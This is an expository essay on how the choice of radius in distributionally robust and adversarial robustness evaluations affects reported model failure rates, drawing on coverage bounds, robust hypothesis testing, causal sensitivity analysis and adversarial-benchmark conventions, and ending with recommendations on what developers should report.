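An arbitrary radius does little harm when its only purpose is to stabilise training. Bonhomme and Weidner show that, in one class of economic models, minimising the worst-case error over a neighbourhood amounts to Tikhonov regularisation, a standard way of stabilising estimates with a penalty. The size of the neighbourhood sets the strength of the penalty. If the resulting model does well on held-out data, it doesn't matter how the developer chose the radius. The developer should then report the held-out loss, because that is the evidence for the model.

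Researchers can also use an arbitrary radius to compare models if they all use the same base distribution, distance and radius, and if the ranking does not depend much on the radius chosen.

A robustness claim with an arbitrary radius gives no assurance about deployment, because there is no reason to believe that the target distribution lies inside the ball, unless the model's worst case is acceptable at every radius. The steadier model fails on 4.5% of requests under any mix of the two kinds, so its developer can promise that rate without choosing a radius. The developer only has to argue that the failure rate on each kind will stay the same.

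### How the number can mislead

Papers use two conventions for the chi-square divergence, so a reader who takes the radius from one paper and the formula from another can get the lowest coverage wrong by three percentage points. For a set of answers with 95% coverage and a radius of 0.111, the formula that Cauchois and colleagues print gives a lowest coverage of 84.7%, while the normalisation used here gives 87.7%.

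Wasserstein radii depend on the units of the data. Suppose a model's failure rate rises by 2 percentage points for every extra thousand words in a request. If the developer records length in thousands of words, a radius of 0.1 lets the average length grow by 100 words and the failure rate by 0.2 points. The same radius lets the average grow by only a tenth of a word if length is recorded in words, with almost no rise in failures. With several features, rescaling only one changes how far it can shift relative to the others, so no single factor converts the old radius into an equivalent new one. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the units but makes the radius depend on how much the features vary in the base distribution.

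A developer can also pick the radius after seeing the results. At a radius of 0.01 over the mix, the original model's worst-case failure rate is 4.3%, lower than the steadier model's 4.5%. At 0.05, the original model's rate is 5.0%, higher than the steadier model's. Each model's developer can therefore choose a radius at which their own model has the lower rate and report that comparison truthfully. A reader who sees only one radius can't tell whether the developer tried others.

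### Just beyond the radius

Even a well-chosen radius may turn out to be slightly too small. For coverage, the damage is gradual. Let $\beta_r$ be the fraction of validation scores below a threshold set for radius $r$, as in the worst-case quantile method. Cauchois and colleagues prove that if the true shift has size $r^\star$, coverage is at least

$$\beta_r-\sqrt{r^\star\,\beta_r(1-\beta_r)},$$

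apart from a small correction for the size of the sample. The theorem holds whether or not $r^\star$ exceeds $r$. The table gives this lower limit for sets meant to have 95% coverage.

| Radius the developer allowed for | True shift 0.01 | True shift 0.111 | True shift 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.8% | 87.7% | 73.2% |
| 0.01 | 95.0% | 90.9% | 79.1% |
| 0.111 | 97.6% | 95.0% | 87.5% |

A coverage guarantee weakens only gradually as the true shift exceeds the radius. With a threshold set for a radius of 0.01, a true shift of 0.011 lowers guaranteed coverage by less than 0.1 percentage points. A fixed model's failure rate also changes gradually, because it cannot differ between two distributions by more than the total variation distance between them.

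Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study tests that decide which of two known distributions produced the data when an adversary has tampered with a small share of it. They prove that if a test is designed for slightly too little tampering, the probability of one of its two possible errors can tend to 1 as data accumulate. For small enough levels of tampering, this can happen even when the assumed level is only a tiny fraction below the true level.

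Their construction needs only three outcomes. In one instance of it, the two distributions are as follows.

| Distribution | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 49.0% | 50.8% | 0.2% |
| $q$ | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

Only $p$ can produce outcome 3, so if the adversary can only delete observations, a single occurrence proves that $p$ is the source. But an adversary who can delete 0.2% of the data can remove every occurrence.

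Suppose the statistician allows for the deletion of only 0.18% of the data. The test is then based on the assumption that at least 0.02% of data from $p$ will still show outcome 3, so the absence of outcome 3 counts as evidence for $q$. If every outcome 3 is deleted from data drawn from $p$, this false evidence outweighs the true evidence from outcome 2, which is slightly more common under $p$. Each observation then favours $q$ on average, so collecting more makes the error more likely. By a normal approximation, with 220,000 observations the test chooses $q$ about 98% of the time. A test designed for 0.2% deletion would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

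Vallinayagam and colleagues prove similar results for adversaries who add or replace observations. Overestimating the amount of tampering is safer because the test remains valid, but the test may then need far more data than the true amount requires.

Unlike coverage, a test turns the combined evidence from many observations into a single yes or no. A small change in the average evidence can therefore reverse the answer, while a failure rate would change only a little. This makes a radius that is slightly too low more dangerous in a test that monitors deployment or chooses between two model versions than in a reported failure rate.

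### Benchmarks in causal inference

Researchers who estimate causal effects from observational data also depend on a number they cannot learn from the data. They adjust for the variables they measured, but an unmeasured variable, called a confounder, may affect both who receives a treatment and how those people fare, which would bias the estimate. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett note in *sensemakr*, a guide to their software, that this bias stays constant as the sample grows. Distribution shift also stays the same however large the sample is.

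The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's approach is to limit the strength of hidden factors with a number $\Gamma$. In the form described in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026), it limits how far the odds of treatment can differ between two units that look identical in the data. If their probabilities of treatment are $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, then

$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_2/(1-\pi_2)}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

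At $\Gamma=1$, hidden factors do not affect which of two matched people receives the treatment. At $\Gamma=2$, if exactly one of the two received it, the chance that it was the first lies between one third and two thirds. Researchers raise $\Gamma$ until their conclusion no longer holds and report that value, which is much like a breakdown radius.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, add a way to judge whether such a value is large. Their robustness value is the share of the remaining variation, in both treatment and outcome, that a confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero. For a regression, it follows from the $t$-value and the degrees of freedom:

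$$RV=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right),\qquad f=\frac{|t|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{df}}}.$$

Cinelli and Hazlett apply it to a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages held more favourable attitudes to peace. With a $t$-value of 4.18 and 783 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is 13.9%. They use gender as a benchmark for interpreting this value. The attackers targeted women for sexual violence, so within a village gender was probably the strongest influence on who was harmed. A confounder as strong as gender would explain at most 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% of that in injury, too little to eliminate the effect. A confounder three times as strong would leave 32% of the estimate, which would no longer be statistically significant.

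A sceptic now has to name a plausible confounder several times as strong as gender, which is more productive than arguing about whether 13.9% is large.

Benchmarks can mislead too. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect and a hidden confounder exactly as strong as an observed variable. Adjusting for the confounder should have reduced the estimate from 0.5 to zero, and their formal bound gave that answer. The usual informal benchmark, which uses the observed variable's measured strength, reduced the estimate only to 0.31, because omitting the confounder had distorted that measurement.

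The choice of benchmark also matters, because a weak observed variable can make a result look more robust than it is. Cinelli and Hazlett also reject universal thresholds for the robustness value, since whether a strong enough confounder is plausible depends on the study's design and on expert knowledge. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) also proposes none. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) adds that researchers can define the relative importance of observed and hidden variables in many ways, each giving a different robustness check, and that the values depend on which variables were observed. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) still lists the use of such expert knowledge as an open problem.

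The method nevertheless carries over to distribution shift. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) considers researchers who reweight the participants in an experiment to resemble a new population. To judge how much a hidden characteristic could matter, they leave out one observed characteristic at a time and measure how much the weights change. A developer could similarly predict the failure rate in a past deployment without accounting for the language of requests, then measure the error. The error shows how much overlooking a variable of that importance would distort the prediction. A more important variable could still exist, as *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) also cautions.

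### Fixed perturbation sizes

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, mostly uses conventional values for the radius. In the usual test, an attacker may change each pixel of an image by at most $\varepsilon$, and researchers count how many images the model still classifies correctly. This is a worst case over a Wasserstein ball of infinite order, in which no probability mass moves further than $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, a common value is 8/255, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

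Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found no stated reasons for the conventional perturbation sizes. Of 22 papers from three major conferences, 12 gave results for only one size. When they compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images, had the lowest error of the four at 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). They also proved that for any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there are two classifiers such that one is more robust at every size on the first list and the other is more robust at every size on the second.

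The same radius can also mean different things on different datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, turning one digit into another requires changing at least one pixel by 0.88, so robustness to changes of 0.3 is a reasonable requirement. On a set of German traffic signs, a change of 0.07 can be enough to turn one sign into another, so a classifier whose output must stay the same under changes of 0.3 cannot label both signs correctly.

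Gilmer and colleagues question the shape of the set as well as its size. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. A larger $\varepsilon$ does not solve the problem, because shifting an image by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change, while other changes of the same measured size are obvious.

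A conventional radius is best defended as a standard for comparing results from different papers, not as a description of attackers. It prevents each team from choosing the value that favours its own method. It also takes less computation than a full curve over radii, which requires many more attacks on each model.

This defence has some empirical support. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured full curves for 30 models. With a limit on the change to each pixel, only one pair of models reversed order at sizes above the conventional value, so the ranking at that value is a fair guide to the ranking at larger ones. But with a limit on the total squared change, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places as the size varied.

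Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve. This avoids choosing a single reference value, but it weights every size equally up to the point where all the models fail, and that weighting also needs justification.

A fixed radius also becomes less reliable once developers train for it. Risse and colleagues saw the curves of two models bend near the perturbation size used in training, which may mean the models had learned to withstand changes up to that size but few larger ones. An evaluation should therefore include some radii that developers did not know in advance.

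### What to report

A developer who makes a robustness claim should give readers enough information to recalculate it and judge whether its premise is plausible. This includes the base distribution, the distance with its normalisation or units, and whether the ambiguity set reweights kinds of request or individual results. The developer should also say how they chose the radius and whether they chose it before seeing the results.

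The most useful addition to such a claim is a plot of the worst-case loss against the radius. *Welfare at Risk* (2025), which estimates how badly a policy could affect the people it serves worst, plots its bound against the chi-square radius. In simulations, it also records how often the bound holds for the true target at each radius, and it calls a bound that fails "a false reassurance". A developer with records of past deployments can do a rougher check by counting how many had a loss that exceeded the curve.

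Known shifts marked on the curve serve the same purpose as gender in the Darfur study. A short report on the original model could contain these points.

| Shift | Chi-square radius | Worst case, mix only | Worst case, individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Largest of five past shifts (hard share 14%) | 0.018 | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Hard share doubles | 0.111 | 5.6% | 10.2% |
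| Hard share triples | 0.444 | 7.4% | 16.5% |

A customer who expects to send three times the usual share of hard requests can read off 7.4% without having to choose a radius. If they also suspect that their hard requests are harder than those in the test, 7.4% is too optimistic, and the last column gives a more cautious limit.

Perhaps few researchers will report this much unless journals or customers ask for it. In the 2017 issues of three leading political science journals, Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 papers that set out a strategy for estimating causal effects without a randomised experiment, and only four of them included a formal sensitivity analysis.
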